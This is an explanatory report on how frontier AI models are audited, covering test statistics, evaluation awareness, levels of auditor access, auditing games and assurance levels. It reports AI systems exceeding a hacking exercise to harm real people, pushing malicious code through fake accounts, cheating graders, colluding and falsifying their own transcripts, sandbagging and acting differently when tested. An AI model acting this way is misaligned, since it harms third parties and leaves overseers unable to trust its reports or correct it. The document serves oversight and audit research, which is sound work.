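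This mandate created a supply of auditors within months, as its supporters would predict, but it did not create steady demand or common standards. Two years later, the regulator was still missing most of the apparent faults in a sample of 32 reports. The auditors were forgiving, and one compared the law to the first pancake, which is "always pretty awful" but has to come before the better ones.

Illinois's law on frontier developers avoids New York's worst mistake, because its fixed thresholds and public list will let outsiders know which developers must be audited. But New York's Local Law 144 prescribes a formula and a table of results, so the Comptroller's staff could recheck the reports. Illinois prescribes neither, which will make a careless audit of a frontier developer harder to spot.

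## Why the same tests say less about generative models

New York's formula works because a hiring tool does one fixed task. A general chatbot does many, so such a simple comparison isn't possible.

A generative model's possible inputs have no limit. Even if a user picked each word of a 20-word message from only 100 sensible options, there would be 10⁴⁰ possible messages, and a conversation may contain dozens of messages that each affect the later answers. An auditor of a hiring tool can sample from the people who applied, but an auditor of a chatbot first has to decide what population of conversations to sample from.

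A generative model's outputs have no single correct value. Two different answers to a question about a rash may both be fine, or one may leave out the symptom that should send the user to hospital. Someone has to judge each answer. Human graders are slow and often disagree, so testers may use another model to grade the answers, but that model also makes mistakes.

Small changes in the wording of a request can change a generative model's answer. A model that refuses to write malicious code may write it for a user who describes the task as homework or asks in another language. A refusal during a test is therefore good evidence of how the model responds to that phrasing, but much weaker evidence of how it responds to others.

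Results also vary between runs of the same test, because models usually choose each word partly at random. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise five times would have had about a 31% chance of missing this behaviour.

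The product people use may also differ from the model auditors test. Developers add standing instructions, tools such as web search, and filters that block some requests and answers. AISI ran Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. For an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version. Testers have good reason to remove filters, because a filter can hide what a model can do and a determined user may get around it. But the results then apply to a system that ordinary customers never use. A bank that builds an assistant on the same model will add its own instructions and account data, and a test of the original model does not cover that combination.

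### The statistics of rare failures

An impact ratio describes an average, so a few thousand applicants are usually enough to estimate it. The worst harm from a generative model might come from one conversation in a million, and ruling out something so rare takes far more tests.

Suppose a model fails in a proportion p of conversations and an auditor runs n independent tests. The chance that every test is clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

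(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this, the chance of a clean result would be less than 5%.

| Clean tests, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, in ten million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
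| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 |

So after 3,000 clean tests, a popular chatbot could still be failing 10,000 times a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so an auditor who saw one would need about 4.7 million tests, with no further failures, to rule out a rate above one in a million.

A low rate of dangerous responses is less reassuring when determined users can keep trying. If each attempt to get dangerous instructions has a 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer may be able to spot and block such a user, but a test of the model does not measure the developer's monitoring.

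Even the 3/n bound depends on assumptions that real test sets often don't meet. The tests must be independent. If an auditor writes 100 scenarios and rewords each one 30 times, and the model treats the rewordings alike, the 3,000 tests count as only 100 and the bound is 3%. The grader must also recognise failures. A grader that misses half of them doubles the bound to 6/n.

Most importantly, the tests must resemble real use, because the bound applies only to the kind of conversation the auditor sampled. Suppose a model always gives dangerous advice about one medicine, which comes up in one conversation in 10,000. A random sample of 3,000 real conversations has a 26% chance of including at least one about that medicine. An auditor who writes the prompts and never thinks of the medicine will miss the problem even after three million tests, because extra tests reduce only the error due to chance.

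### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures what its users think it measures. An auditor who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon might give it exam questions in microbiology. A high score may show only that the model has learned the textbooks, not that it could guide a beginner through laboratory work.

METR's time horizon measure shows how hard it is to test what generative models can do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The unit is easy to understand, but the same proportional increase can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than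 tasks that take two minutes. A model that moves from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore advanced much less than one that moves from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both time horizons have grown tenfold.

Test tasks are also tidier than most work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and that AI agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because the tasks and methods behind them differ, but noise is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

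Some models also raise their scores by cheating. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests used to grade it, and on another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The time horizon METR calculated depended heavily on how it treated these attempts. New York's auditors don't face this problem, because a hiring tool can only return a score.

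METR's newest results show that models are becoming harder to measure as they improve. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence on how well public models do the kinds of work that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

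METR needed longer tasks because the best models were completing most of the old ones. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, described the effect on time horizon estimates in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a developer's safety framework required extra safeguards once a model reached 24 hours, an auditor could not tell from this estimate whether the model had reached the threshold.

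Longer tests cost more to build because people also have to complete the tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. By the time the work is finished, newer models may be able to do those tasks.

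Open-ended tasks have no automatic score, so METR's staff had to judge the results themselves. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A second auditor can check a report that a model passed 80% of a set of coding tests, but a rating such as "borderline above the bar" depends much more on who is judging.

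### Leaked tests and undetected abilities

A test loses value if its questions or answers get into a model's training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include published tests. A model can then give the right answer from memory, and its score will overstate how well it handles new questions. Similarly, a model that has learned to refuse the requests for dangerous help in a published safety test may still answer new ones.

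A test can leak even if the developer never sees the questions. *How to game the METR plot*, also on LessWrong, points out that METR's data contained only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025, and that their topics were public. A developer that trained its model on similar tasks could raise its score, perhaps without meaning to. One reader replied that the upward trend also rests on six years of results and on other data sets. That is a fair defence of the trend, but it doesn't help an auditor judge a single model.

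Auditors can keep their tests secret and replace them often. But outsiders can't check whether secret tests are any good. The tests are also hard to keep secret, because an auditor who tests a model on the developer's own servers has to send the developer the questions.

A model that completes a dangerous task clearly has the ability, but one that fails may still have it, because the testers may have written poor instructions, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too early. METR (2026) tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 before release using five tasks and ten business days of access. Someone with more time and better tools might find abilities that testing on that scale missed. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not try to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as its developer intends.

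When a model failed basic questions on a subject, evaluators used to be able to reasonably assume that it could not do expert work in it. That argument stops working once models pass the basic tests, which is why the LessWrong post on benchmarks raises the concern that evaluators could run out of tests that put an upper limit on a model's ability.

A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *Comparative analysis of black box methods* cites preliminary evidence that language models may do this when a high score would lead to retraining or stricter safeguards. Tests for bad behaviour have a related problem. UK AISI looked for signs that three Anthropic models would sabotage AI research and found none. But the test could have missed a model that attempts sabotage only when it is confident of success, which UK AISI warned a sophisticated model might do.

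### Models that recognise a test

A generative model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently from how it would with ordinary users. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. By contrast, a tool that scores CVs by a fixed formula gives the same score whether an employer or an auditor submits the CV.

A closely related study from the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026), tested whether models respond differently depending on who seems to be using them. The researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's apparent identity. They ran Anthropic's Claude models inside Claude Code, a programming tool that can show the model the user's email address, and added a short note with the user's name and job.

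The researchers used 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known AI figures, invented people at the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans. For each identity, they gave the model 100 items on each of four tasks: predicting its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimating its chances of solving hard problems, grading answers, and responding to requests that were close to harmful.

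The effects were small on average. Claude's confidence that it would act as it had predicted was 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known AI figures than with ordinary users, and its estimated chance of solving hard problems was 1.5 points lower. It also gave grades that were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It refused outright about as often with both groups.

For some people the effects were much larger. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own predicted behaviour fell by 5 points. It treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often than average and gave her substantive help 8.1 points more often. With the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points and substantive help fell by 13. Well-known AI safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest effects.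 The people most likely to test a model for safety may therefore get some of the least typical results.

Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with control identities on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower for Askell in 22 of them, and the difference was statistically significant in 16. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, as GLM-4.6 did in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models mentioned it in less than 3% of cases, although their answers still shifted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. An auditor who relied on written reasoning to detect this effect would usually miss it in the newest GPT and Claude models.

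This study shows that a detail as minor as an email address can change the results of a test, but it does not show that models behave well for auditors and badly for everyone else. Two of the four tasks measured the model's predictions of its own behaviour or performance, not the behaviour or performance itself, and Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in the shifts. An auditor can also easily avoid part of the problem by using ordinary-looking accounts and repeating tests under several identities.

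AISI found more direct signs of evaluation awareness when it investigated its July incident. In the worst case, Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI recreated the exercise in simulation and tried other models. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were in a test. Better training could explain the improvement, or the models may have behaved well because they recognised the test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about the cause, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The cause matters because an improvement that depends on recognising a test may disappear in real use.

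Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the incident, recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. The report found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the targets of its attacks were simulated, but gave invalid justifications for this. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

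Evaluation awareness seems to be common. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated tests and found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell whether the test results are too favourable, too unfavourable or about right.

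It isn't obvious whether a model that thinks it is being tested will act more or less cautiously. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, sorted Qwen3-32B's remarks about being in a test according to what it thought the test was for. When the model treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions, it was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply. An auditor who assumed that awareness always makes a model more cautious would have adjusted those results in the wrong direction.

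### Sampling real use

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors should not rely on test environments alone. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes him as saying that auditors must "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". An auditor could, for example, have people review a random sample of real conversations. This would largely avoid evaluation awareness, and the sample would resemble real use.

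Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote its study, told Krywko that sampling random interactions "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". A new model has no public conversations to sample before its release. Even afterwards, a sample contains only what users have already tried.

Chiodo's approach works better for frequent harms, such as bad medical advice. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 500 conversations, a sample of 5,000 would contain about ten cases, and the auditor could estimate the rate without guessing how people phrase their questions. But reviewers would need access to private conversations, which would require consent or careful removal of personal details.

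Steinhardt's objection is very hard to answer for catastrophic risks. If a model can help with a biological weapon, the first real case may be the disaster that the audit was supposed to prevent. Auditors therefore have to look for that ability with artificial tests before release, even though the model may recognise that it is being tested. Speaking to Krywko about models that adapt to their users, Steinhardt said, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

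### What behavioural tests can still do

Behavioural tests find serious faults, sometimes quickly. In UK AISI's July exercise, 10 of 122 runs across several models contained unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. The 3/n bound limits what an auditor can conclude from a clean result, but a single confirmed attack is enough to show that a model can carry one out and sometimes will.

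Automation makes large samples practical, because one model can write test prompts, send them to another and grade the answers. If each short conversation cost two cents to run and grade, three million would cost $60,000, which a large developer could afford. But three million long tasks at $100 each would cost $300 million. For short conversations, then, the number of tests is probably a smaller obstacle than making them resemble real use and grading them accurately.

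Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an automated search for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts from its tests, training and other internal work for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. But an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it left out a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Both searches also looked for a problem that Anthropic could already describe.

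A generative model that does only one task can be tested much like a narrow system. If an employer uses a chatbot with fixed instructions to score CVs, an auditor can apply the methods for hiring tools and also score each CV several times to measure random variation in the results. The inputs are still somewhat open-ended because a CV is free text. An applicant could hide an instruction in it that tells the model to give a high score, but the auditor can test for that too.

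A single legal duty can also narrow what an audit has to test, even for a general chatbot, such as a rule that it must admit to being an AI when a user sincerely asks. The answer is close to yes or no, so grading is fairly easy, but people ask in many ways. Earlier tests mostly used questions written by researchers or machines, such as "Are you a robot?" UK AISI instead asked 784 people in 49 countries how they would try to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Tests built from their answers should resemble real use much more closely. The same approach would work less well for questions about building weapons, since people who want to build one are unlikely to answer a survey.

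Researchers disagree about how far behavioural tests of a general-purpose model can be relied on, and better evidence could settle much of this disagreement. Before a release, auditors could record the failure rates they expect for particular kinds of request, such as questions about medicine doses. Some months later, they could compare these predictions with the failure rates in a random sample of real conversations. Lawmakers could reasonably rely on pre-release tests for common harms if the predictions were close for several models in a row, but not if real failure rates were often ten times higher than predicted.

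Rare and deliberate misbehaviour needs a different experiment, because a random sample of conversations would seldom contain any. Developers could train several copies of a model, give some of them a hidden fault that appears only in unusual circumstances, and ask auditors to find the faulty copies without knowing how many there are. The share of faulty copies that auditors missed with black-box access would directly measure the limits of these tests. Repeating the experiment with auditors who could also inspect the models' internals would show how much that access adds.

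## How much access to the model an auditor needs

Most outside evaluators of frontier models have only black-box access, meaning they can send prompts and read the answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that this is not enough. They pointed out that finding no problems in a model's answers doesn't guarantee that the model is safe. They also worried that weak audits could falsely reassure the public, and that black-box access could become the permanent standard because early audits relied on it.

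Developers have resisted giving auditors more access. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than access to its source code, such as comparing inputs with outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, supports outside assessment "in appropriate contexts", but warns that outsiders may be unable to repeat a developer's tests exactly if the tests depend on trade secrets or on infrastructure the developer can't share securely. A detailed description of a safeguard could also help someone get around it.

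These worries have some basis. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that an evaluator who sees the probability of each possible next word may be able to work out details of the model's size and design. A malicious evaluator could get help planning a cyberattack from a version of the model that never refuses requests. Evaluators who work for several developers might carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Training data and user logs may contain personal information.

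Charnock and colleagues think that leaks are unlikely and that precautions used in other industries can probably manage the risk. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own staff may be a bigger risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

Most people in this debate think black-box testing has some use, but they disagree about when an auditor needs deeper access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box testing as the necessary minimum, because it provides direct evidence of how the system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access.

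### What each kind of access reveals

Casper and colleagues distinguish five kinds of access. They call the fifth "outside-the-box" because it concerns the company and its records more than the model.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers, sometimes with its written reasoning | Run test questions and try to provoke bad outputs |
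| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as word probabilities or certain activations | Measure behaviour more precisely and guide attacks with the probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis on the full model through the developer's servers, without copying the weights | Almost everything that white-box access allows |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Search systematically for failures, study the model's internal workings and look for dormant abilities |
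| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, logs and the developer's own test results | Check how the company made its decisions, trace problems to their causes and design better tests |

Gradients are numbers that show how a small change in one part of the model's calculation would change its output. An auditor who has them can search for a harmful prompt step by step instead of guessing. These prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester is very unlikely to think of them. However, an auditor can sometimes do without the audited model's gradients. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this search on an openly available model and then trying the prompts it found on the closed ones.

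Further training, known as fine-tuning, is harder to replace. Researchers have almost completely removed models' safety training by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who tries this learns what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what a customer could do if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

White-box access may also help to show that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot changes its answers to suit the user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only try many examples, but white-box access would let them train a classifier to guess from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier could do this, the model would probably be unable to tailor its answers this way. This is stronger evidence than a list of examples in which the problem didn't appear, though a better classifier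 might still succeed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect.

An auditor cannot learn who approved a model's release from access to the model alone. Brundage and colleagues list other evidence an auditor might need, including board minutes, incident reports, records of how the company used its computing power, and interviews with staff. The auditor can check these sources against each other. For example, the auditor might read in a release checklist that a team had tested whether the model would help with biological weapons, then find in the logs that the team had tested an older version. An engineer could then say whether anyone had noticed.

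Time also limits what an auditor can learn. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate things a developer can grant. They combine the first two into three levels, to define more clearly the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update. A big jump in ability might justify grey-box access and substantial information. White-box access and comprehensive information would suit a step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

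### Trading access for data and computing power

An auditor who can't get more access might compensate with more queries or a more powerful method of analysis. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to answer one question about a model. They varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries it received and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. For each combination, they trained the probe 64 times with different random choices and measured how well it did on cases it had not seen. If two combinations performed equally well, an auditor could substitute one resource for another.

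The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. It resembles New York's impact ratio, but subtracts one group's rate from the other's instead of dividing them. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate.

More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was fairly large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. With an error of 0.10, an auditor might report a gap of 10 percentage points when the true gap was 20. Access made little difference because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, which the auditor could already see. For this kind of audit, New York would gain more from requiring better data than from requiring access to the inside of hiring tools.

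In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. For example, if an auditor submitted the CV of a woman whom a hiring tool had rejected, the developer might return the result for a similar man whom the tool had accepted. The probe had to detect the swapped answers from 1,500 small classifiers.

The researchers scored this task by AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of swapped answers a detector catches against the share of honest answers it wrongly flags, as its threshold for suspicion changes. The area under the curve equals the chance that the detector gives a random swapped answer a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. For example, if three swapped answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the swapped answer scores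 higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

A probe given only the model's predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A bare "accept" or "reject" doesn't show which CV produced it. Access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average. Access to the hidden layer (one stage of the model's calculation) nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Queries beyond about 100 per model helped little.

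This is the study's strongest evidence for deeper access, but an auditor has two other ways to catch this kind of cheating, neither of which was possible with the probe. An auditor who runs the model independently doesn't have to trust the developer's answers. One with only black-box access could send the same CVs through an ordinary customer's account and compare the results.

The third task was to detect lies told by four openly available language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers used existing transcripts in which the model either answered truthfully or followed an instruction to deceive. They gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instruction.

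| What the probe could see | Transcripts used for training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 100 | 0.92 |
| One hidden layer | 3,000 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer helped slightly more than using thirty times as much data. Nearly all of the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

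The benefit of full access also varied widely between models. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral's model. With Mistral's model, more data could make up for the missing layers. A law that based its access requirement on a study of one model could set the wrong requirement for another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new settings, models lied by giving a different answer under pressure than they gave under neutral conditions. The probes there did no better than guessing, with scores of 0.49 for Meta's Llama and 0.47 for Mistral's model. More training data often made the results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, and more access also made them worse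 for some kinds. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to lie. An auditor looking for a model that deceives people without instructions would need a better method.

Even a detector with a score of 0.98 can give mostly false warnings if lies are rare. Such a detector might catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, then in a million replies it would catch 900 of the 1,000 lies but also flag about 50,000 honest replies, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct.

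In the study's first two tasks, each model took only five numbers as input, so the results may not hold for a commercial hiring tool, let alone a chatbot. The simulated auditor could not choose its next query based on earlier answers, read documents or interview anyone. Goyal and colleagues point out that other methods might do better with the same resources. Most importantly for the dispute with developers, the study's version of "access" covered a model's outputs and layers but not gradient-based attacks or fine-tuning, two of the main reasons Casper and colleagues want white-box access.

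### Auditing games

Researchers have tested auditors on models with planted faults, in experiments called "auditing games". In one, which Samuel Marks and co-authors published in 2025, teams searched a language model for a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found it, while a team that could only query the model did not. This supports deeper access, but doesn't establish whether the weights, the training data or both made the difference. A single game also can't separate the effect of access from the skill of the teams.

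A larger experiment, *AuditBench* (2026), points the other way. Researchers planted hidden behaviours such as flattery and self-promotion in a set of models and trained the models not to confess to them. They then gave an AI agent different auditing tools and measured how often it identified the behaviour. The most successful tools needed only black-box access, with extra software to help the agent use them well. White-box tools helped with some models. In one group, they raised the average success rate from 40.2%, with the agent's basic abilities alone, to 46.9%. But even at their best, they did worse than the best black-box tools.

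The results suggest that internal access is of limited use without good tools and people who know how to use them, so a law that gave every auditor the weights might improve audits less than its supporters expect. They don't show that internal access is worthless, since an AI agent may use white-box tools badly and a skilled human might learn more from the same activations.

Auditing games are also hard to run on a large enough scale to be useful. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team tried to detect deliberate underperformance in ten specially trained models. The researchers acknowledge that ten models and one team of auditors were too few to estimate how often such a team would succeed. They tried several of the more promising methods, including some that read the model's internals, only after the game had ended and they knew the answers, so these methods might do worse in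 a real audit.

### The Hugging Face investigation

An investigation in the summer of 2026 showed how much outsiders can learn from a developer's records. In July, OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep apart. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the benchmark scored their work so that they could cheat.

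METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers found and the terms on which they worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models to analyse the evidence.

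They agreed with OpenAI to examine seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions they had, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, whether they attempted concealment, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate. It also excluded everything after July 13, although the agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems.

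The researchers read about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke to nine OpenAI staff in some depth. But they could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not test what it would do in slightly different circumstances. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either.

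OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed only 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

The most useful lesson for auditors is that evidence selected by the company can omit most of the relevant activity. On the first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They traced a sample of messages back to the agents that had written them, and most of those agents were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the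 team back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. The final collection covered a little over 90%.

The extra material changed the findings. The researchers did not discover until the third visit that some agents had falsified their own records by making a transcript show a different command from the one that had run. They found this in about 7% of transcripts, always on a small scale. An auditor who had accepted the first set of records would have missed it, and access to the model's weights would not have revealed it, because the missing evidence was in the logs.

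The investigation also shows the weakness of voluntary access. OpenAI cooperated well by METR's account, but it could have stopped after the first visit. METR admits that its staff worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting, editing and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Another problem was that the team had so much material to read that it relied heavily on AI agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

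### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who spends three weeks sending prompts and one who spends three years inside a company may both report finding no serious problem. Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers judge how much confidence such a statement deserves. They also made the cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Main access | Example of what the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
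|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of a system, plus word probabilities and a few documents and interviews, usually over weeks | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, samples of logs, internal safety documents and wider interviews, over months | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
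| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models and authority to examine any decision, over several years | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records across all computing hardware, with surprise inspections by several teams | The company kept to agreed limits even if it was trying hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

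The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts what staff say. At AAL-2, the auditor checks samples of the evidence but assumes that the samples are typical and that nobody is hiding anything. An AAL-3 audit can detect most concealment, and an AAL-4 audit should work even if the company cheats whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues think that verifying an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China might one day require AAL-4.

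Higher levels also cover more of the company. An accurate audit of a popular chatbot can still give the wrong impression if the company has a more dangerous model that the audit didn't cover. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an audit limited to public products would not have examined it.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors had already carried out a few assessments at AAL-1 by January 2026. AAL-2 still required agreed methods and better ways to protect trade secrets, which Brundage and colleagues expected by the middle of that year. Under the Illinois act, auditors check whether a developer followed its own framework. This resembles part of AAL-2, but the act doesn't explicitly guarantee them any access to the model.

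The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not yet feasible, mainly because nobody has a reliable way to prove that something did not happen. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor must account for what all of a company's chips were doing, and can't rely on the company's own logs if its staff could have edited them. AAL-3 therefore needs cryptographic records showing that a particular training run used a particular amount of computing power. AAL-4 also needs hardware that can prove what it has been running, and inspectors would take some chips apart to look for tampering. These tools are not ready for use across a whole company.

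AAL-3 also faces organisational obstacles, because it requires someone other than the developer to pay the auditor and an oversight body to receive the unredacted reports. No American law on frontier AI yet provides for both. Brundage and colleagues estimated that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

### Protecting secrets during an audit

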